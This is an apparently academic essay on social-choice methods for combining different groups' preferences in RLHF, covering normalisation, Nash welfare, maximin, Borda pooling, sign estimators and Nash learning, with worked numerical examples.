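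**Dividing each group's scores by their range**, the difference between the highest and lowest, removes that effect. Economists call this method *relative utilitarianism*. It assumes that every group has the same amount at stake between its best and worst responses. Group 1's range is 3 and Group 2's is 2, so P is worth 1 and 0.5 to the two groups, and Q is worth 0.4 and 1. If the developer must choose a single response, P wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Tripling Group 2's scores would also triple its range, leaving these numbers unchanged.

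Now add a response R that scores 6 with Group 1 and 0 with Group 2. Group 1's range doubles, which halves the worth of its points:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| R | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q now wins, although neither group has changed its mind about P or Q and the developer doesn't choose R. Any R that scores more than 3.6 with Group 1 and 0 with Group 2 has this effect. Nash welfare with its zero at S would still choose P, because R's product is zero. (If the policy could mix responses, R would be less irrelevant. Giving Q and R half the time each is worth 3.6 to Group 1 and 1.0 to Group 2, which is at least as good as P for both.)

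Setting the zero at each group's worst response had the same weakness, and a language model's list of possible responses has no natural end. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper, avoids a separate choice of list by normalising over all sequences up to a maximum length. It studies a service that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as departments of a company, and maximises the sum of the groups' values weighted by group size. Each group's rewards are non-negative, and either the highest is 1 or they all add up to 1. Neither version subtracts the lowest score, so both depend on where the zero is set, and the sum loses its immunity to shifts. For example, if the developer adds 2 to Group 1's scores before dividing each group's scores by its highest, Q wins by 1.64 to 1.5.

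Normalising doesn't stop groups from exaggerating either. Sun, Chen and colleagues prove that a group with any preferences can gain by lowering its reported reward for its least-liked response, if that reward is above zero. In the range-normalised example without R, Group 2 could claim to find P as bad as S, and Q would win by 1.4 to 1.0. The paper proposes payments as a remedy, which suit paying customers better than hired annotators. If Group 2's false report leaves Group 1 worse off by 0.6 and Group 2 better off by only 0.5, a charge equal to Group 1's loss makes the lie unprofitable.

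**Dividing by the standard deviation** assumes that a change of one standard deviation, measured over some distribution of responses, matters equally to each group. The reference policy is a natural source for that distribution, but the one in the example always gives S, so both standard deviations would be zero. With a policy that gives P, Q and S equally often, they are about 1.23 and 0.82, and P wins by 3.66 to 3.42. If the policy also gives R, with all four equally likely, Q wins, as it does under range normalisation. But a response that the policy rarely gives has less influence. P keeps its lead until R's probability reaches about 3.6%, whereas under range normalisation P loses it as soon as R is possible.

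Both kinds of division also amplify weak preferences. If a group hardly cares which response the model gives, its fitted scores consist mostly of estimation error, and stretching them to the common range or standard deviation gives that error as much influence as another group's strong preferences. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) similarly takes each stakeholder's list of weights on the criteria for allocating hearts and scales it to length one before averaging the lists. A stakeholder can therefore say which criteria matter more, but not that the whole question matters little.

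**Anchoring** uses two items that every group ranks in the same order, and assumes that the gap between them is worth the same to each group. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of two people who both like bananas most and coconuts least, so these fruits can serve as the ends of both scales. Health economists use a version of the *time trade-off*, which assigns 1 to a good state of health and values another state by asking how many years in it are worth one year in the good state.

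A developer could ask every group to compare the same careful and careless summaries of a news story. If the fitted gap between the summaries is 2 points for Group 1 and 1 point for Group 2, each of Group 2's points counts as much as two of Group 1's, and Q wins by 2.6 to 2.5 in units of the gap. Adding R to the list changes none of this. Temperature also cancels if a group's annotators are as consistent about summaries as about everything else.

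The anchors must not be too obvious. With a gap of six points, annotators would choose the better summary 99.75% of the time, so a hundred comparisons would most likely all go the same way and give no finite estimate of the gap. A chain of closer comparisons avoids this. The assumption that the gap is worth the same to everyone is harder to justify, since journalists may care more about careful summaries than other people do. Using several anchors on different subjects would make the result depend less on any one of them.

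Here is how many of Group 1's points one of Group 2's points is worth under each method:

| Unit | P, Q and S | Preferred | After adding R | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted scores | 1.0 | P | 1.0 | P |
| Range | 1.5 | P | 3.0 | Q |
| Standard deviation, equal probabilities | 1.5 | P | 2.7 | Q |
| Shared anchors | 2.0 | Q | 2.0 | Q |

The "Preferred" columns compare only P and Q. With fitted scores or anchors, R would win once it became available, because Group 1 likes it so much.

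Normalizing each group's scores by range, standard deviation or anchors makes the sum invariant to separate shifts and rescalings of those scores, as Nash welfare is once it has a zero point. Sen's impossibility result still applies, so each method has to use information beyond the groups' scores for P and Q. Range normalization uses the list of responses, standard deviation normalization uses a distribution, and anchoring uses two further items.

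### Pooling the comparisons does not give the sum

A developer might hope to avoid this choice by fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons and letting it find the average. But the pooled fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, even if all annotators have the same temperature. Halpern and colleagues prove this by setting the derivative of the usual loss to zero. If $z$ is a randomly drawn response and every response can have its own score, the best-fitting scores $r^*$ satisfy

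$$P(y\text{ beats a random }z)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(z))\big].$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, and the right side increases with $r^*(y)$, so the Borda score and $r^*$ give the same ranking. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry.

Borda and the sum often agree, but not always. Suppose Group 2's scores double, to 2 for P and 4 for Q. Q then has the higher sum, 5.2 to 5.0. In the pooled comparisons, Q beats P 51.1% of the time, P beats S 91.7% of the time and Q beats S 87.5% of the time. Averaged over the other two responses, P wins 70.3% of its comparisons and Q wins 69.3%, so the pooled reward model ranks P first. Doubling Group 2's preference for Q over S from two points to four raises the rate at which it chooses Q only from 88% to 98%.

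The damage can be unlimited. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer a response to the alternative by one point, and 30% prefer the alternative by $M$ points. However large $M$ is, the response wins at least 51% of comparisons, so the pooled fit scores it higher. With $M=10$, the response leaves the average user 2.3 points worse off than the alternative would.

Aouad and colleagues also work out whom the pooled fit favours when utility is a weighted sum of features and the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights point in the direction of an average of the users' weights, with each user counted in proportion to the variance of their choices. This variance is 0.25 for a user who splits 50-50 and about 0.05 for one who chooses the same way 95% of the time, so confident users count for less. But as a user's utilities grow, the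 variance falls only in inverse proportion to their size, so the user's contribution levels off instead of vanishing. Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that the most decisive users are ignored in the limit therefore seems too strong. The pooled fit comes close to the plain sum when users are very noisy, and to a sum that uses the standard deviation of each user's score differences as the unit when they are very decisive.

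Pooling can also go wrong through the choice of prompts and comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how welfare changes when one source of training data gets slightly more weight. At the usual RLHF solution, these changes cancel only on average across sources, whereas each would be zero if the weights were best for utilitarian welfare.

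The Borda result assumes that the data contain the true choice rates. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that many datasets have only one label per pair, or replace several labels with the majority's choice. Fitting to majority labels gives the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the example with Group 2's scores doubled, Q narrowly beats P and easily beats S, so majority labels would put Q first. A single label per pair has a similar effect on the fit, but it records only one sampled choice, and Q would win the recorded comparison with P only 51.1% of the time.

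### The sign estimator

Majority labels agreed with the sum in that example because the two groups were the same size. Two groups of equal size lie at equal distances on either side of their average, so their departures from it cancel, and one response beats another more than half the time exactly when its total score is higher. Aouad and colleagues extend this to any population whose disagreement is symmetric around the average utility. Their *sign estimator* aims to recover the ranking of responses by average utility from pooled comparisons, without knowing who made each one.

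The method changes only the loss function. The usual loss rewards a model for matching how often people choose each response. The sign estimator instead maximizes the number of comparisons in which the annotator's choice has the higher score. If 51% of people prefer one response in a pair, the best scores rank that response higher, by any margin. Since a count gives no gradient, Aouad and colleagues approximate it with a smooth S-shaped curve whose steepness they adjust during training.

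If utility is a weighted sum of features, the estimator recovers the average weights up to a positive factor, under some conditions on the data. That is enough for training with a KL penalty, because $\beta$ can absorb the unknown factor. For more general utilities, the ranking alone doesn't determine the trained policy. The method also needs a lot of data. The bound on its error falls roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

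Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 43,834 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. The annotators were 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer each answer, and the researchers fitted utilities to those probabilities. They treated the average of these utilities as the truth and measured how far the sign estimator and ordinary pooled fitting were from it. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 63° with pooled fitting and just over 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked differently from the true average fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. When the researchers multiplied the variance between users by twelve, the shares were 18.2% and 11.2%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that tracks users' identities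 and sorts them into two, three or five clusters.

These results are encouraging, particularly because the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. With real annotators, the assumption could still fail badly. In the earlier case where 60% of a group prefer one response by three points and 40% prefer the other by five, the sign estimator would rank the majority's choice higher, although the other response scores higher on average.

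The estimator doesn't supply a common unit either. Aouad and colleagues assume that every user chooses with the same amount of noise, so they add the fitted scores without rescaling them. In their experiment, a persona for which GPT-4o-mini gave more extreme probabilities had larger utilities and counted for more in the "true" average. Part of that difference may reflect how easily a language model can predict someone, which has little to do with how much the person cares.

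### Whether any unit is arbitrary

One objection to the table of units is that a utilitarian developer can get either P or Q by choosing the method that produces it. Harsanyi replied, in a passage Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote, that anyone who makes rational and impartial choices must act *as if* they compared people's utilities, even without enough facts to do so objectively. He compared this to decisions under uncertainty, where a rational person acts as if they had assigned probabilities to everything. The analogy shows that a policy always implies some exchange rate between groups, but not which rate is right.

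Philosophers disagree about where the rate comes from. Broome thinks the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, while Jeffrey thought it lets us derive them from a social ranking we judge to be fair. According to Jake Nebel's online comment on an overview of the theorem, Broome also thinks we are already making the comparison when we judge whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another. On that view, the developer would settle the unit by considering particular cases, such as whether replacing Q with P is worth what Group 2 loses, rather than by discovering the unit first and then deciding whose gain matters more.

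Utilitarians can therefore admit that the unit is a convention and argue that a stated convention is better than an unstated one. If a developer publishes the anchors and the resulting rate of 2.0, Group 1 can object that the news summaries were a bad choice, and the developer can recalculate with better anchors. The developer can also publish the rate at which the verdict changes. If every plausible method put the rate below 1.8, the dispute over units would not affect the choice between P and Q. Under Nash welfare, the exchange rate depends on the zero points and the available responses, so the groups would have to work it out after the fact.

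Even when the choice of unit is made openly, a developer who has already seen the table could pick whichever unit gives the answer they prefer. The obvious safeguard is to fix the anchors before collecting comparisons of the disputed responses, and to change them only for reasons unrelated to who would win.

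## The case for the worst-off group: comparing levels

Even if every group accepts the same unit, the question of who should benefit remains open. Suppose a change to the policy would give nine groups 2 points each and take 10 points from a tenth. The change raises the sum by 8, so it counts as an improvement by that measure no matter how badly the model already serves the tenth group. Under maximin welfare, the change makes things worse if the tenth group was already the worst off.

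John Rawls gave the best-known argument for prioritizing the worst-off in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, because they could not assign probabilities to the positions, they would have to live with the result, and some results would be intolerable. Harsanyi replied that they should treat every position as equally likely and so maximize average utility. For a language model, Rawls's argument is more convincing when a group could suffer serious harm, for example from bad medical advice, than when it merely dislikes the model's tone.

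Maximin also appeals to people who worry about minorities, since it gives a small group the same claim as a large one. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single averaged objective puts minority groups at a disadvantage from the design stage. Its evidence comes from controlled preference data with fixed clusters and mainly supports learning each group's preferences separately. A sum that weights groups equally also ignores their size, but maximin adds concern for how well off each group is.

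### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the rule into preference training. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;V_g(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each step, the algorithm computes every group's value from its fitted reward model, finds the lowest value and updates the policy to raise it. If the developer doesn't know the groups, the method first finds them by assigning each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, refitting the models and repeating.

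In a small experiment with the 2019 language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger experiment with the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups. The sorting procedure put every annotator in the right group after four rounds. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but did worse than chance on the minority's, predicting only 42%.

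GPT-4 then judged the trained policies against the original Tulu2-7B. For one pair of groups, the policy from the ten-to-one data won 45% of comparisons by the minority's standards, and the MaxMin policy won 60%. The MaxMin reward models came from an even split of annotators, so the fairer comparison is with the policy trained on a single reward model fitted to an even split, which won 52%. For the other two pairs of groups, the MaxMin policy's advantage over the even-split policy was only 2 to 3 points, which could easily be chance with 50 test prompts.

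Follow-up work has concentrated on practical weaknesses. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) points out that if the worst-off group is also small, its reward model has few comparisons to learn from. The paper's method lets the groups share features learned from everybody's data, much as Zhong and colleagues do. In one test, the majority wanted short film reviews and a 1% minority wanted reviews that were mostly positive but also short. Sharing features raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a policy trained on the true rewards. In a test on school mathematics problems, it raised the score of a 5% minority from 0.14 to 0.29, but the original method did better when the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the data.

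Another weakness is that an algorithm that updates only for the lowest group ignores every other group's reward at that step. *APPA* (2026), a method for groups whose data stay on separate machines, gives every group some weight at each step because learning can otherwise stall once the lowest group improves. It gives more weight to groups that training has served badly so far. This is still close to maximin, which *MPO* (2025) relates to weighted sums. The lowest value is also the smallest weighted average that any choice of weights can produce. At the maximin mixture of P and Q, the corresponding weights are 0.36 for Group 1 and 0.64 for Group 2, so one of Group 2's points counts for 1.8 of Group 1's, the same rate as under Nash welfare.

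According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make the aggregation rule more explicit, but some links between preference training and social choice are still at the preprint stage and not settled practice.

### What it takes to name the worst-off group

The MaxMin algorithm finds the lowest value by comparing raw outputs from separately fitted reward models. This is a *level comparison*, which *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) defines as a judgement that one individual's welfare under one alternative is at least as great as another individual's under another. In the table of P, Q and S, Group 1 scores Q at 1.2 and Group 2 scores P at 1.0. Maximin selects Q because 1.2 is higher than 1.0, which assumes that Group 1 is better off with Q than Group 2 is with P, and no pairwise comparison tests that assumption.

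Economists have worked out exactly how the choice of rule depends on such comparisons. d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, study rules that

- rank two outcomes using only people's utilities in those outcomes,
- prefer any outcome that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and
- treat people alike.

If the ranking must also stay the same when each person's utility shifts separately but all keep a common unit, the only such rule is the sum. Suppose instead that it must stay the same when one increasing function transforms everybody's utility. With two mild further conditions, which the sum also meets, the only rule is then *leximin*, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. (Plain maximin is indifferent between values of 1 and 1 and values of 1 and 100. Leximin prefers the second.)

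The reason is easiest to see when two groups disagree about two policies and both of Group 1's values are lower than both of Group 2's. A single increasing function can turn any four numbers ordered this way into any other four in the same order, so the rule's choice can't depend on whether Group 1 stands to gain 0.01 or 100. In such cases, the rule must either always favour the worse-off group or always favour the better-off group. It can't treat every case as a tie, because a slightly larger gain for one group has to count as an improvement. One of the mild conditions rules out always favouring the better-off group.

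Maximin allows no trade-offs because it compares levels but not gains. Many people will find this too strict, since it rejects a change that would barely harm the worst-off group and enormously help everyone else. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that comparing only levels saves much effort, and think that an observer who can compare people at all should be able to compare both levels and gains. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) credits them and Roberts with identifying the rules that go with different degrees of comparability. Comparing both levels and gains makes intermediate rules possible. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), a paper on sharing cuts in electricity production fairly, mentions a mix of the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. For P and Q, a weighted average of the mean value and the lowest value selects P until the weight on the lowest exceeds two-thirds.

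The 1977 paper also explains why Nash welfare needs a definite zero for each group, and why knowing only that the groups share a zero isn't enough. If separate changes of unit and a common shift don't affect a rule, then separate shifts don't affect it either, so Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again.

### Both unknowns matter

When the policy gives P with probability $t$ and Q otherwise, maximin equalises the groups' values, $1.2+1.8t$ and $2-t$, at $t=2/7$, or about 0.29. Tripling Group 2's scores, as in the comparison with Nash welfare, moves the best share of P to 1. Separate shifts change the result too:

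- Adding 2 to Group 1's scores puts Group 1 above Group 2 for every $t$. Only Group 2's value counts, so the policy always gives Q.
- Adding 2 to Group 2's scores changes its value to $4-t$, and the policy always gives P.

Neither shift changes any predicted choice, and a change in temperature alone could produce the tripling. The sum needs only a common unit, and Nash welfare needs only a zero for each group. Maximin needs both units and zeros that are comparable across groups, and the Bradley-Terry fit determines neither. If both groups' scores triple or both rise by 2, the best share of P under maximin stays at 0.29.

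Other increasing functions are safe only if they transform the values of whole policies. Squaring every score before averaging would move the best share of P to 0.24, because averaging squared scores does not give the square of the average score.

Differences in scale also arise in practice. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tested reward models for unequal treatment of demographic groups, found that the models' scores were not all on the same scale, and used a normalised gap to compare them.

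The problem of levels is easy to miss in some of the theory. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every reward, which has no effect on maximin, but their choice of features does affect it because it shifts the parties' values by different amounts. Mukherjee and colleagues use a similar linear reward. They mention that earlier work subtracts a fixed vector when computing values, and omit this step for clarity because their results hold either way. The subtraction lowers every policy's value equally when there is only one group, but with several groups it can change which group's value is lowest, and therefore which policy the guarantees describe.

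Mukherjee and colleagues also state a lemma that identifies the worst-off group without comparing levels. They claim it is the group whose own ideal policy, under a KL penalty, has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads its probability most widely. This can't hold for arbitrary scores, because adding a constant to a group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing either group's ideal policy. Adding 3 to Group 2's scores makes Group 1 the worst off under every mixture of P, Q and S, and adding 3 to Group 1's scores instead makes Group 2 the worst off. Entropy is higher when the gaps between scores are small, so the lemma would tend to pick out groups with weak preferences or erratic annotators.

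### Repairing the comparison

The simplest fix is to apply maximin to each group's gain over the reference policy. Any constant added to a group's scores then cancels, so adding 2 to either group's scores leaves the best share of P at 0.29. But tripling Group 2's scores still raises that share to 1, because the gains have no common unit.

This repair also makes the rule favour the group that has gained least, which may not be the group that is worst off. If the reference policy served one group badly and another well, Rawls would give the first group priority, but a rule based on gains treats both as starting from zero.

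A developer can remove the unit as well by dividing each gain by the largest gain the group could get from any available policy:

$$\frac{V_g(\pi)-V_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\max_{\pi'}V_g(\pi')-V_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Adding a constant to a group's scores changes neither the top nor the bottom of this fraction, and rescaling the scores multiplies both by the same number, so the fraction stays the same. For two groups, maximising the lower fraction gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, in which P has a 55% share and each group gets about 73% of its largest possible gain.

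The drawback is that the result depends on which responses are possible. If we add a response that scores 4.2 with Group 1 and 0 with Group 2, Group 1's largest possible gain rises from 3 to 4.2, and the best share of P rises from 55% to 77%, although the best policy never gives the new response. One defense is that Group 1 now gives up more when it compromises and deserves something in return. That is a reasonable view of bargaining, but it fits poorly with Rawls's concern for the worst off, because the group with the better prospects benefits.

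For a language model, the largest gain is also hard to measure. The developer would have to train a separate policy for each group, and that policy might score highly by exploiting errors in the reward model. An inflated maximum makes the group look worse off than it is. Limiting how far the policies may drift from the reference policy would help, but the result would then depend on the limit. If the reference policy is already ideal for some group, that group's largest gain is zero and the fraction is undefined.

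A third option is to stop using fitted scores to compare levels. Rawls compared people by their shares of goods such as income, rights and opportunities, not by how satisfied they were. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, likewise allow the numbers in a welfare rule to represent something other than utility, such as life expectancy. A developer could compare how often the model gives each group false medical information, a measure with the same unit and zero for everyone. This seems the most promising way to use maximin where serious harm is possible, but it offers little help with tone or format, where the preferences themselves matter. Somebody also has to choose the measure, and d'Aspremont and Gevers warn that others may disagree with the choice.

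The table shows the best share of P in a mixture with Q under each rule, before and after four changes to the scores. The rows marked "gains" measure each group's scores from its value for S, the reference response, so the zero point moves with the scores. The plain Nash row measures them from a fixed 0. Where a figure matches the "Original" column, that kind of change never changes the rule's result.

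| Rule | Original | Common rescaling (both × 3) | Separate rescaling (Group 2 × 3) | Common shift (both + 2) | Separate shift (Group 1 + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Nash welfare | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% | 11% |
| Maximin | 29% | 29% | 100% | 29% | 0% |
| Nash welfare, gains | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Maximin, gains | 29% | 29% | 100% | 29% | 29% |
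| Maximin, gains as a share of the largest possible | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

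## Whether strength of preference should count between groups

When Group 2's scores triple, the utilitarian choice moves from P to Q, while the Nash choice stays the same. So far this has counted in favour of Nash welfare, because a fall in the group's temperature alone can triple its scores. But the scores could also triple because the group cares three times as much, and a utilitarian thinks the policy should change in that case.

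Suppose a model can explain medicines in plain or in technical language. Group 1's members struggle with dense text, so a plain answer is worth 100 points to them and a technical one nothing. Group 2's members find plain answers slightly dull. A technical answer is worth 1 point to them and a plain one nothing. Assume for now that these points are real and comparable, and that both zeros are correct. If the model answers plainly a share $t$ of the time, the Nash product is

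$$100t\,(1-t),$$

which is largest at $t=1/2$. Each group gets its way half the time, exactly as it would if both had only 1 point at stake. The total is 50.5 points, compared with 100 if the model always answered plainly. Starting from the even split, doubling Group 1's gain would add 50 points and doubling Group 2's would add half a point, yet Nash welfare counts these as equal improvements. The utilitarian's complaint is that this throws away the most important fact about the case.

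### Whether intensity ought to count

Some defenders of Nash welfare would accept the even split. In Moulin's shared radio example, someone who loves jazz twice as much as the other jazz fans gets no extra airtime, and many people find that fair. If utilities are summed instead, a group that cares a hundred times as much about everything gets its way on almost every question. A strong preference can also have a weak moral claim. For example, one group might care passionately that the model should never discuss someone else's religion.

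The medicine example is harder to defend in this way, because Group 1 needs plain answers rather than just liking them. A developer could handle needs separately by first requiring that every group get answers it can understand, then using Nash welfare to choose among the remaining options. The utilitarian will reply that sorting preferences into needs and tastes already involves judging how much each group has at stake.

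Nash welfare can also give extra weight to a group through exponents. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the best share of plain answers is $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$, so a weight of 3 for Group 1 and 1 for Group 2 gives 75%. Nash welfare remains scale-invariant as long as the developer does not derive the weights from the scores. Changing the weights affects the result more gradually than changing the units does in a sum. If Group 2 has a weight of 1, Group 1 would need a weight of 99 to get plain answers 99% of the time, whereas maximizing a sum gives Group 1 plain answers all the time once it has slightly more at stake than Group 2.

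Everything so far assumes that the developer knows the points. Someone who thinks intensity should count could still refuse to add fitted scores, because comparisons may not measure intensity. Adding the scores gives more influence to annotators who answer consistently and to groups whose members agree. For example, the group split 90-10 had an average lead of 8 points but a fitted lead of about 2.2, so it would lose to a united group with a lead of 3 in the opposite direction.

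A utilitarian can answer that a noisy measure is better than none. Suppose that intensity and consistency vary independently across groups, and by equal amounts on a logarithmic scale. The best guess is then that a group with tripled scores cares $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ times as much. Using this figure for Group 2 gives totals of 4.73 for P and 4.66 for Q, so P wins, whereas using the full tripled scores would select Q. This is a reasonable way to handle an imperfect measure, but it requires knowing how much of the variation comes from each source, which can't be determined from the comparisons.

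### Response times and other signals of strength

The developer could look for a better measure of preference strength, such as response time. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and an annotation interface can record how long each choice takes. Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method sorts an annotator's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. It uses only the order of the times. A choice with nothing to compare it to contributes the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

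The method compares response times only within one annotator, since people differ in their usual speed. A choice made in one second by a fast annotator and one made in three seconds by a slow annotator may express equally strong preferences. In simulations with random differences in speed, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit while using 61% to 83% as much data. A rival method that put all the times on one scale did worse than ignoring them. Comparing times within annotators is therefore sensible, but it also discards whatever the times might have shown about who cares more.

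Real response times were less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses, with four judgements per comparison. They measured the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark:

- Response times, sorted within annotators, performed poorly. The interface also asked for justifications and ratings, which may have stretched the times and hidden the signal.
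- Annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear", again sorted within annotators, improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.
- Agreement among the four annotators, sorted across the whole dataset, improved accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary fit with about 30% fewer comparisons.

Agreement between people, the signal that worked best, is the least helpful for comparing groups. Four people may agree because they all care a lot or because they all have the same mild preference, and agreement is one of the things that a fitted scale already fails to separate from intensity. The experiment does show that information about strength can help a reward model predict choices. Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a measure of how well a model learns the relative sizes of gaps, designed to stay the same when the utilities are rescaled.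 Even a perfect result would therefore not show whether two groups' units are equal.

Better timing data would not remove the difficulty. In the drift-diffusion model, which Kaufmann and colleagues use in some of their simulations, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. The evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger. If the strength of preference, the noise and the threshold all double, every choice comes out the same way and takes just as long. Times and choices together can identify more than choices alone, but the unit of preference strength is still a convention.

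Other, more detailed questions have the same limit. A second comparison from each person does not provide a common unit for strength of preference, and neither does a rating, because annotators may use labels like "clear" and "slight" differently. The developer could ask what people would give up to get their preferred response, such as minutes of their time, but would have to assume that a minute is worth the same to a retired person and to a parent of small children.

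### Ranking policies instead of comparing scores

If no signal supplies a common unit, a more radical option is to stop comparing or multiplying scores. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, argue for this in a setting where several people have different reward functions for the same decision problem. Watching someone act optimally can reveal their reward function only up to a shift and a scale, so the paper strongly favors methods that neither change affects. It counts earlier methods based on Nash and egalitarian welfare among those that are affected. However, Nash welfare is affected only by shifts, and only if the zero point doesn't move with the scores.

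Their alternative uses each person's ranking of policies. An ordinary voting rule could combine the rankings, but even a modest decision problem has far too many policies to list. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid shape, and a person's rank for a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume taken up by policies that person likes less.

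With a single prompt and the responses P, Q and S, the shape is a triangle with one response at each corner, and the points inside are mixtures. Group 1 prefers P to all other policies and Q to 40% of them. Group 2 prefers Q to all others and P to 50%. *Borda count*, applied to policies, adds these ranks, so P beats Q by 1.5 to 1.4. The best mixture gives P a share $t$ that maximises

$$\big(1-0.6(1-t)^2\big)+\big(1-0.5t^2\big),$$

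which is about 55%. Tripling Group 2's scores or adding 2 to Group 1's changes nothing, because each group still ranks all the policies in the same order. The method needs neither a common unit nor a reference policy. It does use the relative sizes of the gaps within each group, since these determine how the group ranks mixtures.

Another rule in the paper, the *proportional veto core*, lets each coalition veto a share of the policies equal to its share of the people, so two equal groups can each veto half. Group 1 prefers 60% of all policies to Q, so it can block Q. Group 2 prefers only half of all policies to P, so P just survives, as do all mixtures of P and Q that use P at least 9% of the time. The rule prevents either group from being neglected but leaves most of the choice open.

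Using ranks still involves a comparison between groups, because adding them assumes that overtaking 10% of the policies is worth the same to everyone. Volume is therefore another way to normalise, and like dividing by the range, it depends on which other policies are possible. For example, adding an exact duplicate of P turns the triangle into a pyramid and raises P's best share, including the duplicate's, from 55% to 72%. Halpern and colleagues discuss the same weakness in ordinary reward learning, where paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the others.

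Language models make the problem worse because they have so many possible responses. A policy drawn at random from the shape mixes all of them, so its value is close to the average. With 10,000 responses, the standard deviation of its value is about a hundredth of that of the scores. Any policy that is noticeably better than average for a group then outranks nearly all others, so all the sensible policies rank near 100%. Policy aggregation seems better suited to problems with a limited set of meaningful actions than to open-ended text.

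### Nash learning from human feedback

Another way to avoid scores is to work directly with the share of people who prefer one response to another. Majorities can form a cycle. If a third of a population ranks three responses A > B > C, a third ranks them B > C > A and a third ranks them C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single score per response can reproduce this pattern.

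*Nash learning from human feedback* looks instead for a policy that no other policy beats on average. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers the response from that player's policy. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by switching to another policy. In the cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. If one response beats every other by majority, the policy always gives that response. Halpern and colleagues explain that, without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the result for each prompt is a *maximal lottery*, a rule that voting theorists have studied for decades.

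Nash learning is named after Nash equilibrium, and it can give a very different result from Nash welfare. With 60 news listeners and 40 jazz fans, news beats jazz by majority, so Nash learning plays news all the time, while Nash welfare gives news 60% of the airtime and jazz 40%.

Nash learning needs no zero point, but its result still depends on temperature. When the two equal groups' choices are pooled, P beats Q 56% of the time and S 84% of the time, so the method always gives P. If Group 2's temperature falls to a third of its value, Q beats P 55% of the time and S 88% of the time, so the method always gives Q. A more consistent group still has more influence, but that influence is limited because nobody can choose a response more than 100% of the time. With perfectly consistent annotators, P and Q would tie, and the outcome would depend only on how many people prefer each response.

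### How much average welfare a method can lose

Someone who gives up on measuring intensity may still want to know how much average utility this loses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by *distortion*, the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average utility. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy achieves half the average utility that was possible. They study the worst-case distortion over all populations, given unlimited data.

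Their bounds assume that everybody's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everybody chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with the same temperature $\tau$. Write $\eta=1/\tau$, so that a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound, even if the policy must stay close to a reference policy. Standard RLHF does worse. With no limit on drift, its distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$, and for large $\eta$ its worst case is at least about $\eta$, or twice the best possible.

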